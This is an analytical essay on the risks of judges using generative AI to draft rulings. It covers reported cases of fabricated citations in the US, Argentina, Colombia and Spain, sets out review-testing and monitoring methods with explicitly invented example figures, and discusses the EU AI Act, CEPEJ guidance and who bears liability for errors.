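Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, without permission and against his chambers' policy. Every draft normally went through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but somebody had docketed an early draft by mistake. He had told staff about his ban on generative AI only verbally, and has since put it in writing.

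On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, his order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted the law, made factual claims that the record didn't support and mentioned four people who don't appear in the case. Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public documents on the docket. He too wrote that an early draft had gone out without the usual review, and called this "a lapse in human oversight".

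By these accounts, the mistakes got through because nobody reviewed the drafts, and nothing in either court's procedure stopped an unreviewed text from becoming a ruling. This is the practical argument for a lock on issuing as well as on drafting. Neither judge explained who had docketed the draft or how it happened.

Green, who directs Fordham University's law and ethics center, questioned this explanation in the same press report. He asked whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that two judges had accidentally released drafts and that AI had been misused in both. He suspects that judges may docket unverified drafts more often than these two cases suggest. If he is right, the AI errors revealed an existing habit, and a written review procedure alone gives little protection.

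Wingate's replacement order is better evidence about review. He issued it three days later, when everybody involved knew that the first version was unreliable. But it still cited a case that doesn't exist, and he incorporated it into a later injunction. According to an appeal ruling quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a partisan blog post, the false citation came to light only at the appeal hearing. Whoever corrected the order probably concentrated on the errors that the defendants had listed. A court that finds one invented passage in a draft should treat the rest as unchecked, or discard it.

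Wingate described the mistakes as "clerical", meaning that someone had failed to confirm information, not that the core reasoning was wrong. The appeal court rejected this. In passages printed in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), it complained that he had removed the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. Overley (2026) reports in *'Grave Errors'* that the appeal court removed Wingate from the case in October 2026 because of what it called "extraordinarily grave errors". Similarly, if a reviewer deletes an invented earlier conviction from a draft criminal judgment, the sentence may have lost one of its grounds, so the judge has to reconsider it.

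Both judges introduced new checks. In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now reviews every draft independently before he sees it, and the clerks print every cited case and attach it to the final version. Printing the cases is a simple way to expose one that doesn't exist, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong breath reading. Attaching the test printout would be the equivalent check for that.

Errors in a ruling can also spread to other cases. Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* reports that investors suing another drug company cited the CorMedix opinion to support their own case, then withdrew the citation after the defence objected.

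### Similar failures in criminal cases

In Colombia, a court uploaded a draft judgment that analysed the evidence, stated a conclusion on the defendant's criminal responsibility and carried a signature. The court said it had uploaded the file by mistake and that the decision wasn't final. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the Supreme Court found signs of generative AI in the analysis and sent the case to another judge because the draft raised reasonable doubts about the lower court's neutrality.

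In Esquel, southern Argentina, a judge sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained a line from an AI assistant saying that point IV was re-edited and "ready to copy and paste". Point IV rejected the defence's objections to the most important evidence against the man, the camera footage and an expert report. In Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the appeal judges concluded that the trial judge's supervision had been deficient or absent, because he had signed the text with that line in it. They annulled the conviction, but a higher court reversed their decision. In Spain, the judiciary's governing council opened disciplinary proceedings against a judge who had left his questions to ChatGPT in a ruling, according to APD's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT*.

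The Esquel appeal judges admitted that they would never have discovered the use of AI without the leftover line. A judge who deletes such a line but checks nothing else does not leave that evidence in the judgment.

### What a missed error costs

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the reviewers. All the figures in it are invented. Call an error material if it could change the outcome or the sentence, or if it misstates why the court convicted. Then:

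faulty judgments issued = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If 4 per cent of 1,000 drafts contain a material error, 40 drafts are faulty. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of them stop 28 and issue the other 12.

Suppose also that writing a judgment by hand takes 40 minutes, the form takes 6 and the review takes 15. Each case then saves 40 − 6 − 15 = 19 minutes, or about 317 hours over the 1,000 cases. Repairing the 28 drafts at half an hour each would take up 14 of those hours.

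The catch rate presumably depends on the time that judges spend, so a court can't choose the two separately. With invented catch rates for four lengths of review, the results are:

| Review time | Catch rate | Time saved per case | Hours saved in 1,000 cases | Faulty judgments issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 20% | 31 minutes | 517 | 32 |
| 15 minutes | 70% | 19 minutes | 317 | 12 |
| 25 minutes | 90% | 9 minutes | 150 | 4 |
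| 34 minutes | 95% | None | 0 | 2 |

Going from a three-minute skim to a 15-minute review takes 200 more hours and prevents 20 faulty judgments, or 10 hours for each. Adding another ten minutes requires about 21 hours for each further faulty judgment prevented. If a court reported only the time saved, the three-minute skim would look like the best result in the table.

Judges also make mistakes when they write by hand. To do no worse than that, reviewers need a catch rate of at least:

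1 − (error rate by hand / error rate of drafts)

If 1 per cent of handwritten judgments contain a material error, the reviewers must catch 75 per cent of the errors in the drafts to match that rate. If they caught 70 per cent, they would issue 12 faulty judgments per 1,000, compared with 10 if written by hand.

Better software lowers the share of faulty drafts that reviewers need to catch, but it may also make them less careful. In 1,000 drafts, if the share of faulty ones fell from 4 to 1 per cent and reviewers still caught 70 per cent of them, the number of faulty judgments would fall from 12 to three. If reviewers instead caught only 20 per cent, it would fall to eight.

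The time saved depends just as much on the 40-minute figure for writing by hand. If writing by hand takes only 20 minutes, the form and the review together take a minute longer than that.

### What logs can show

A court needs to replace these invented figures with its own. Asia Business Daily's *AI Guidebook for Judges on Safe Use in Trials Released* describes a checklist in South Korea's guidebook for judges, with questions on whether the judge made the final decision and whether somebody separately verified the AI's output. These are good questions, but a judge who checked nothing can still answer yes, and the program's automatic logs are harder to fill in carelessly.

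A very short review time shows that the judge did not check the draft properly, since nobody can check a two-page judgment against a file in 20 seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the judge did check it, because the judge may have taken a phone call with the draft on the screen.

The share of the text that the judge changed is a poor measure, on its own, of whether the review works. Changing "two months" to "three months" alters one word but adds a month to the prison sentence, while a judge who dislikes the program's style may rewrite half a page without correcting anything. The log should record whether each change affected a fact, an article of law, the sentence, a reason or only the wording. It should also count changes of outcome separately. With a decision-first form, these should be rare, and each one means either that reading the draft exposed a problem or that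 the judge completed the form too quickly.

A low rate of changes is ambiguous, because both good drafts and careless review produce it. Using the same invented figures, a careful judge finds a material error in 0.04 × 0.7 = 2.8 per cent of drafts. The chance that this judge corrects nothing in 100 drafts is 0.972 to the power 100, or about 6 per cent, so a run of 100 untouched drafts would be a reason to question the review. But if only 1 per cent of the drafts are faulty, the same judge has about an even chance of correcting nothing in 100. The court therefore can't interpret the log without an independent estimate of how many drafts are faulty.

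Counting reversals on appeal badly undercounts errors, because someone has to notice the mistake, object in time and appeal. In a Georgia case reported by CBS News, a trial judge signed an order written by one side's lawyer that cited at least one invented case. The school district appealed, and the appeal court called it "regrettable" that the trial court had missed the errors. A count of reversals would include that order, but it would miss a California trial court's order about visits to a family dog, which cited two nonexistent cases and was upheld on appeal. Reason's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains that the man who appealed had lost the right to object because his own lawyer had failed to spot the invented cases and had put them in the proposed order.

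In both withdrawn federal rulings, lawyers for the other side found the mistakes, but a defendant in a summary case often has no lawyer. He may notice if the judgment lists a conviction he never had, but he is unlikely to know whether the court applied an outdated article of law.

### Seeded-error tests

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewers find. The court takes closed or invented case files, removes the names, and prepares a draft for each. It then adds a deliberate mistake of a known type (a seeded error), such as a wrong date or a missing defence, to some of the drafts. Judges who did not work on the original cases review the drafts with the full file, under their normal time limits.

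Nobody should plant errors in live cases. If the judge missed one and the program failed to remove it, the court would convict or sentence someone based on an error it had planted. A promise to remove the errors before the judgment is issued isn't enough, because Neals and Wingate each reported that a draft went out when it shouldn't have.

Catching all of 29 seeded errors supports a catch rate above 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.9 to the power 29, or about 0.047, and it would be smaller still for a lower rate. With one miss allowed, the court needs 46 errors:

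0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 0.048

With 45 errors the result is about 0.052, just above the 5 per cent limit. To support a catch rate above 95 per cent, the reviewers would have to catch all 59 errors in a test of 59.

These tests are hard to pass, so failing one is only weak evidence that a judge is careless. A judge who catches 95 per cent of errors on average has only about a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29, and about a 32 per cent chance of passing the longer test. If ten judges split the 29 errors between them, a perfect score supports a claim about the group's average but is little evidence about any one judge.

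The types of error in the test matter as much as the number. A judge who finds 29 wrong dates hasn't shown that he or she would notice a missing letter. Testing all five types separately to the same standard would take 145 seeded errors, 29 of each. A court could start with omissions and wrong numbers, which are probably the most common material errors in drink-driving drafts.

The court also has to decide how many drafts to leave without planted errors. If 4 per cent of real drafts contained an error, a rate invented for this example, the court would need 725 drafts to get 29 errors. Planting an error in one draft in four reduces this to 116 drafts, which at 15 minutes each take 29 hours to review, or about three hours for each of ten judges. But judges who find a mistake in every fourth draft will look harder than they do at work, so the catch rate in the test is the highest the court can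 expect in practice. The court can also use the clean drafts to measure how often reviewers "correct" something that was right.

For live cases, instead of planting errors, the court can have two people independently check a random sample of issued judgments against the files. If one finds six errors, the other finds five, and three are the same, they have found eight between them. The standard estimate of the total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, so both readers have probably missed about two. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everybody to see, which is likely with omissions. Any material error the readers find is in a real defendant's judgment, so the court must have a way to tell the defendant and correct the judgment.

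### Comparing judges with and without drafts

To learn whether the software makes judgments better or worse, the court has to compare judges who use AI drafts with judges who don't, because logs and seeded errors don't show this. Schlegel's framework includes a modest version of this comparison, a monthly review in which the judge checks whether AI reduced drafting time, compares AI-assisted rulings with traditionally drafted ones, and looks for recurring errors. But the judge chooses which cases to draft with AI and may pick the easier ones, which would make AI look faster and more accurate than it is.

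A court can avoid this by having the system randomly assign each case that has passed the exit rules to AI drafting or to writing by hand. Every judge does some of each. In both groups the judge completes the same form first, so that the comparison measures the effect of the draft and not the form. Some judges should also write judgments without the form, so that the court can measure the effect of the form itself. Readers who don't know which method produced a judgment then check it against the file.

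Such a trial could measure time saved quite quickly, but detecting rare errors would take much longer. The court would need about 2,300 judgments in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in faulty judgments from 1 to 2 per cent. Ten judges would need more than two and a half years to fill both groups at the Taipei Times' figure of about 15 drink-driving cases a month for each judge, even if every case were eligible.

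A short trial in two courts, like the one the Judicial Yuan planned for Shilin and Tainan, could miss a doubling of the error rate. It might still reveal serious problems in individual cases. Planting errors in practice files can give earlier evidence of how often reviewers catch them.

### When to stop a trial

The court should write down the stopping conditions before the trial starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. It should suspend drafting immediately if:

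- it issues a judgment that nobody reviewed
- an issued judgment contains an invented fact or authority, or a sentence that the judge didn't record
- the judges as a group fail the seeded-error test by a margin set in advance
- the second readers find too many material errors in a sample

The last condition needs a numerical limit. If the court is willing to accept 12 faulty judgments per 1,000, it should expect about one in a sample of 100. At that rate, it would find four or more by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, so four is a reasonable point at which to stop. The court could resume after finding the cause and retesting.

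A change in the law or the model should also pause the trial until somebody repeats the tests, since the earlier results come from a different program. The court should end the trial if the time saving disappears once judges review the drafts properly. That would be a useful finding, but the office that paid for the software may not accept it, so the people who decide whether to stop shouldn't be the people who built or bought the program.

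### Whether monitoring threatens judicial independence

Judges have good reasons to dislike this monitoring. A court president who can see that one judge takes 25 minutes over a draft and another takes five may press the first to speed up. If the log also shows who changes the program's wording, judges who want promotion may stop changing it. Monitoring intended to keep judges in charge could then lead them to defer to the program.

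The higher court in the Argentine robbery case made the strongest legal version of the argument. In *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, decided in March 2026, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut held that deliberation is secret. It reasoned that a judge doesn't have to account for the materials he used or rejected, because he would otherwise lose the freedom to decide according to his own understanding. It also pointed out that the province's code protects judges from improper interference by other members of the judiciary, which would include a court president who tracks their work in a spreadsheet.

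But the same ruling treats the province's rules on AI as binding duties and requires human control to be "real, critical and prior" to the decision. A court administration can't know whether judges meet that requirement if it is never allowed to collect evidence about it. The ruling concerned an attempt to annul one conviction because nobody could reconstruct how the judge had written it. A seeded-error test measures how well a group of judges catches errors in practice drafts, so the ruling is a much better argument against publishing a judge's private notes than against such a test.

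Who holds the logs, and in what form, matters more than whether they exist. One workable arrangement would be:

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The judge | Their own complete log and test results |
| A small panel of serving judges with no role in promotion, discipline or assigning cases | Times, types of change and test results for each judge, under a code instead of a name |
| The court president and the Judicial Yuan | Totals for groups of at least ten judges |
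| The company that built the program | Errors in the drafts, without the judge's identity |

The monitoring log should contain times and categories, not the text of earlier versions, because tentative wording can reveal how a judge was thinking. The dated record of changes to the decision is separate and should be kept with the case. The panel should delete each judge's figures after a fixed period, such as a year, so that nobody can search them if the judge later becomes unpopular.

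Because the figures are coded, the panel can see that a judge signs drafts unread but not which judge it is. The court could allow the panel to identify a judge after a trigger set in advance, such as 50 consecutive judgments with less than a minute of review each. The panel would then talk to the judge privately and offer a retest. A judge who failed it would lose access to the program but keep every case and write the judgments without it. The panel would have no power to question a verdict or a sentence.

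Judges would still face some pressure. Those who know what the program counts can leave a draft open during lunch or change a few words in each paragraph, so the panel should give more weight to the tests than to the times. If the court raises caseloads assuming that drafts save 19 minutes a case, a judge who has to write a judgment without one will fall behind. The court should therefore not raise caseloads until the trial of AI drafting is over.

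## What the law requires, what the defendant is told and what an appeal court can check

A court could keep every record described so far and still give the defendant only the finished judgment. Legal rules determine whether the defendant learns that software drafted it and whether an appeal court can find out how the judge reached the decision. The most detailed are in the European Union's AI Act. The Act doesn't bind Taiwan's courts, but it is a useful test because one of its exemptions depends on whether a person had finished the work before the software began.

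### The AI Act's rules for courts

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. "High-risk" systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a particular set of facts. Under Recital 61, part of the Act's preamble, AI can support judges, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". AI used for purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments, is not high-risk.

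Article 14 requires human oversight and names automation bias. A provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and can disregard or reverse its output. Awareness does little to prevent anchoring, as the dice experiments showed. Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to decide before seeing the output. A program that drafts the judgment before the judge decides could plausibly comply if it came with a training course, a warning and a "reject" button.

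The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance fell behind schedule. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems under the amended Article 113.

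### Whether deciding first avoids the high-risk class

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that doesn't materially influence decisions. Two of its four grounds might cover a drafting tool: the system improves the result of a completed human activity, or it performs a task preparatory to an assessment. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reads both grounds narrowly. Under the draft, a provider can't exempt a system merely by requiring a human to be involved. The draft isn't binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, predicts that the final version will appear by the end of 2026.

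The preparatory ground probably doesn't apply, whether the judge decides before or after the tool drafts the judgment. The Commission limits this ground to tasks that come before the assessment, such as indexing or searching, and a decision-first tool drafts after the judge has assessed the case. A draft-first tool works before the judge decides, but it produces a specific recommendation, which the Commission also excludes.

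The argument that the tool improves completed work is stronger. The Commission requires that a person has completed an activity, that the activity had a result, and that the system improves that result without changing anyone's legal position. A judge who has filled in the scooter form has found the facts, applied the law, fixed the sentence and given grounds for it. If the program only turns those entries into paragraphs, it does not change the rider's legal position.

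The main objection is that the Act's example of an improvement is software applied to a text that somebody has already drafted, whereas this program would start from a completed form and write most of the document. The examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* support this objection. Software that polishes the style of a judge's own judgment qualifies for the exemption, but a program that drafts small-claims decisions from structured case data and legal templates doesn't, because it is too close to the decision. The scooter form is also structured case data. In a footnote to the draft guidelines, the European Commission contrasts clerical transcription with systems that help draft the reasoning of decisions.

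But the small-claims example doesn't mention a judge who has already recorded the outcome. Software that writes up a judge's decision may not be applying the law, unlike software that works out whether the claimant should win. None of the Commission's examples covers a program that starts from a complete decision, so the question remains open.

Taiwan's 2023 program would almost certainly have been high-risk in Europe, because it apparently supplied a sentence and reasons that the judge hadn't entered. A program that uses only what the judge enters could reasonably be argued to be exempt. A cautious court should still treat it as high-risk, since that argument fails if the model adds even one reason the judge didn't enter. Moving sentence suggestions to a separate module wouldn't preserve the exemption either, because the Commission assesses connected modules together.

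A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or economic situation. A program would probably be profiling if it read a driver's criminal record and recommended increasing the sentence for repeat offending, but probably not if it only printed the judge's own view of the record.

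Two simpler tools carry a lighter legal burden. Document-assembly software that only follows fixed rules written by people generally isn't an AI system under the Act. The Service Desk also exempts a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points the draft seems to miss, as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve them. A court could therefore assemble a simple judgment from the form and use AI only to check it. This also looked like the better choice for the practical reasons discussed earlier.

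### Guidance that requires a human decision

The clearest official support for deciding first comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. CEPEJ, its commission on the efficiency of justice, has an AI advisory board, whose views appear in CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The board accepts that generative AI could help with drafting once the judge has settled the essential elements of the decision, and recommends a guided process:

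- the judge gives the AI a template of essential points
- the prompts are standardised
- the AI doesn't respond if the judge hasn't followed the process
- a check confirms that the draft matches the judge's original points

This closely resembles the form and the lock. The board calls the individualisation of sentences indispensable, which is a good reason to count the sentence among the "essential elements". But it doesn't define that term, so a developer might claim that the five entries in Taiwan's program were enough.

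CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts*, adopted in December 2025, are more cautious about where to use such software. They allow AI to propose drafts only in the last phase of a gradual introduction, and only in highly standardised procedures. The suggested pilots include payment orders, small civil claims and standardised administrative fines. For matters involving deprivation of liberty, CEPEJ wants full human judicial intervention, with AI limited to technical support.

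Many drink-driving cases are as routine as administrative fines, but the sentence is usually a prison term, even if the driver can convert it into a fine. The Judicial Yuan chose these cases for its first pilot, but a court following CEPEJ would not start with them and might never include them.

CEPEJ also says that judges may decline to receive AI suggestions and need not justify departing from them. A program that required an explanation only when the judge rejected its suggested sentence would breach this. The scooter form doesn't, because the judge explains changes to their own entries.

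In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name. Judges must read the underlying documents. The guidance doesn't recommend AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots don't reason convincingly, but it accepts generative AI as a possible secondary tool. It doesn't specify whether a judge should decide before asking for a draft.

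The Philippine Supreme Court's framework sets a stricter standard for the decision. According to a lawyer's column in The Daily Tribune (2026), AI output may never be the sole, primary or determinative basis of a ruling, and the human decision-maker must form the legal reasoning and final conclusions independently. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a tool that drafts the judgment first, but the column describes no step in which the judge records those conclusions before using AI.

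Taiwan's AI Basic Act is a framework law that sets out general principles such as human autonomy, transparency and accountability. The Judicial Yuan's guideline, described earlier, specifies more precisely which decisions judges must make themselves. Liu reviewed the law, the guideline and the suspended program, and interviewed judicial trainees and judges' assistants about practice.

All of these rules require a human decision, but most don't specify how to prove that one was made. A judge who skims a finished draft and signs it breaks the English duty to read the documents, but the signature looks the same as that of a judge who completed the form from the file. The advisory board's process would at least prevent a draft from appearing too early, although it doesn't expressly require a dated record.

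The Philippine framework comes closest to requiring evidence, because users must declare that they have preserved the AI's output. Comparing that output with the judgment shows what the judge changed, but not what the judge thought before seeing the output.

### What the defendant is told

CEPEJ gives parties the right to know which parts of a ruling were AI-assisted. The Philippine rules require a plain-language notice that names the tool and explains its purpose, how much it was used and the degree of human control. In England and Wales, judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

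The English approach is reasonable for research, since nobody expects a judge to list every textbook consulted. It is less convincing for the reasons themselves, which the defendant will assume the judge wrote. But to be consistent, a rule requiring disclosure when a program drafted the reasons would also have to apply when a human assistant did.

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, organisations that use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they are using it. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role, but only for a decision taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. A court could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply because the judge decided before there was any output. A stricter decision-first design strengthens this argument and so weakens the right. The court should give the explanation anyway, because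 it already has the record that would support it.

A useful notice in the scooter case could be short:

> Software drafted the text of this judgment from the judge's recorded findings, reasons and sentence. The judge completed the record at 10:42 on 3 June 2026, before the draft appeared. You may ask the court for a copy.

A statement only that the court "used AI" would worry many defendants without telling them anything they could check. The notice should appear in the judgment itself so that defendants can request the record before the appeal deadline.

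### The record and the secrecy of deliberation

The judge in the scooter example first recorded a sentence of three months, then reduced it to two the next day. It's debatable whether the rider should see that change. The Superior Tribunal in Chubut relied on the secrecy of deliberation, which protects a judge's freedom to try out a view and abandon it. If every tentative entry could end up in an appeal, judges might fill in the form defensively or avoid changing it.

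Taiwan's own rule on secrecy is less absolute. Under the Court Organization Act, a panel's deliberations stay secret until the judgment is final. The parties and their lawyers may then apply to read, but not copy, the judges' recorded opinions. The rule was made for panels, and a summary case has only one judge, so it is unclear whether a court would treat the form as a record of deliberation, a private note or part of the case file. The classification matters because Article 33 of the Code of Criminal Procedure gives the defence a right to inspect the file.

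A court should settle this before it introduces the software. One reasonable division would be:

| Document | Defendant's access | Appeal court's access |
|---|---|---|
| Final entries, with the time the judge completed the form | On request, once the court has issued the judgment | Always |
| The program's first draft | On request, once the court has issued the judgment | Always |
| Earlier entries and the reasons for changes | After the judgment is final | In private, if there is a specific reason for doubt |
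| The judge's private notes | None | None |

The final entries reveal little about deliberation, since most of them appear in the judgment anyway. The first draft can reveal slightly more. In the scooter case, it would contain the original figure of three months, so the court would have to redact it or accept that the rider will learn of the change. That wouldn't give him a good ground of appeal, because judges are supposed to correct themselves.

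The third row is a compromise. If the defendant sees the earlier entries only after the judgment is final, he can't use them in an ordinary appeal and depends on the appeal judges to look at them for him.

### What an appeal court can detect

Most faults leave traces, but not all of those traces are in the judgment:

| Fault | What the appeal court needs in order to see it |
|---|---|
| A leftover line from an AI assistant | The judgment |
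| Facts that contradict the legal reasoning | The judgment |
| A case that doesn't exist | The judgment and a legal database |
| A wrong breath reading | The case file |
| No answer to the defendant's letter | The case file |
| A sentence chosen by the program | The decision record and the first draft |
| Reasons that the judge never gave | The decision record and the first draft |

In a Taiwanese summary appeal, three judges can re-examine the facts and the sentence. They can shorten an excessive sentence without knowing whether a judge or a program chose it, which is enough for many defendants. Knowing who or what chose the sentence matters more when it falls within the normal range, as the Shilin driver's six months did, because then nothing about it looks wrong.

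Appeal courts have usually relied on written reasons as evidence that a judge thought about the case. In *Rethinking the Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (2025), Victoria Hendrickx asks whether judges' duty to give reasons needs to change. There is a good argument that it does, because when a program can produce reasons in seconds, they are much weaker evidence of who decided the case. The defendant can still use them to see what to challenge.

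A duty to keep a dated record of the decision would address this problem more directly than a duty to give longer reasons, which wouldn't solve it because software can easily write those too. The record isn't perfect evidence, but it gives the appeal court something to check besides the text of the judgment.

To find that a judge didn't decide, an appeal court would need evidence about how the judgment came about. Use of AI isn't enough, and neither is a clumsy or copied paragraph. More persuasive evidence would include:

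- an outcome or sentence that the judge entered only after opening the draft
- a judgment that went out seconds after the draft appeared
- a sentence in the judgment that doesn't match any entry by the judge
- an admission by the judge or a member of staff

Even these signs can mislead, because a judge might have written the decision on paper before opening the draft and typed it in later. The court should therefore ask the judge to explain them before it draws a conclusion.

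The closest precedent for using the order of events as a legal test comes from Colombia. *Copiar y pegar*, by Giammalva Bonfigli, compares the Chubut case with ruling T-323/2024, in which Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted, under certain conditions, a judge's use of generative AI in a case about health services for an autistic child. The court found that the judge had reached and reasoned his decision before using ChatGPT, so the AI hadn't replaced him. This supports having the judge decide before using AI as a legal safeguard. A dated record would make such a finding much easier to verify.

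### The annulled conviction in Chubut

The robbery case from Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, shows what happens when no such record exists. On 1 April 2025, the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, had approved rules on generative AI, the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025). The trial judge signed the conviction on 4 June with the assistant's remark about copying and pasting still in it.

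The defence appealed, arguing that the judge had weighed the evidence wrongly and hadn't explained why he relied on some items and discarded others. The Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled the judgment on 15 October. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the court also ordered a new trial before a different judge.

The appeal judges took the leftover line as a sign that the judge had used generative AI. According to the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, they then compared the judgment with the directives, which permit such tools under a compulsory protocol, to see how far the judge had complied. The Superior Tribunal overturned the annulment in March 2026 because it was unwilling to void a conviction because of conjecture about how the judge had produced the judgment.

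Both courts had a reasonable argument. The line is strong evidence that an AI assistant worked on that section, and fairly strong evidence that the judge didn't read the final text carefully, but it is weak evidence about who decided that the man was guilty. The assistant described the section as "re-edited", which suggests that an earlier version existed. The judge may have written that version himself and only asked the assistant to tidy it, or the assistant may have written both versions.

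An earlier version of the judgment with a reliable date could have settled much of this. Without one, the appeal judges had to infer too much from a single line. The Superior Tribunal's approach leaves defendants little chance of proving that a judge delegated the decision. A court that takes the same view of secrecy should at least require judges to preserve the first version and let appeal judges read it in private.

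Another report in the AI Incident Database describes the Superior Tribunal examining the judge's conduct as a separate matter. This is sensible because a judge can deserve discipline for signing an unread text even if the evidence fully supports the conviction. A defendant can also deserve a new trial without the judge having broken a disciplinary rule.

### Who answers for an error

The English guidance makes judges personally responsible for their judgments, and the Philippine framework adds that using an AI tool neither excuses the user nor reduces any penalty. A judge therefore cannot blame the program for a wrong breath reading that the judge could have checked against the file.

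But a judge can't reasonably answer for everything. If the court administration installs software that relies on outdated law, allows three minutes for each review and then blames judges for the errors they miss, it benefits from the savings while judges bear the risk. The administration should answer for choosing and testing the software, setting the caseload and deciding when to stop using it.

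The AI Act supports part of this division by giving providers and users separate duties. An organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name counts as the provider. The Judicial Yuan commissioned its program from Chunghwa Telecom. A European body that did the same could be both provider and user, and hiring a contractor wouldn't relieve it of the provider's duties.

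The supplier normally answers to the administration under their contract. CEPEJ wants such contracts to state who is liable for data breaches and system failures. A contract for a drafting program should also cover defects that a judge can't see, such as an update that changes how the program words a finding. It should require the supplier to keep old versions of the model, because an appeal may be filed after the next update.

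None of this compensates the defendant. CEPEJ says the state should take responsibility for harm from judicial errors or failures of generative AI, and shouldn't use the technology's complexity as an excuse. Taiwan's law is much narrower. Under Article 13 of the State Compensation Act, the state pays for harm caused by a judge's work on a case only if the judge has been convicted, by final judgment, of an offence in office connected with that case. Overlooking a software error is not normally a crime, so a defendant harmed by one would not normally be compensated under this article.

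If the program misreads an old conviction and the judge accepts a sentence one month too long, the driver pays about NT$30,000 too much, at NT$1,000 a day. He can appeal if he notices in time. After the deadline, he might try to argue that officials were negligent in buying or maintaining the software, since they weren't acting as judges. That argument seems untested, and the state would probably reply that the software didn't directly cause the harm, because the judge signed the judgment. A court system that introduces drafting software could avoid the dispute by promising in advance to correct such sentences and repay the difference, whoever made the mistake.
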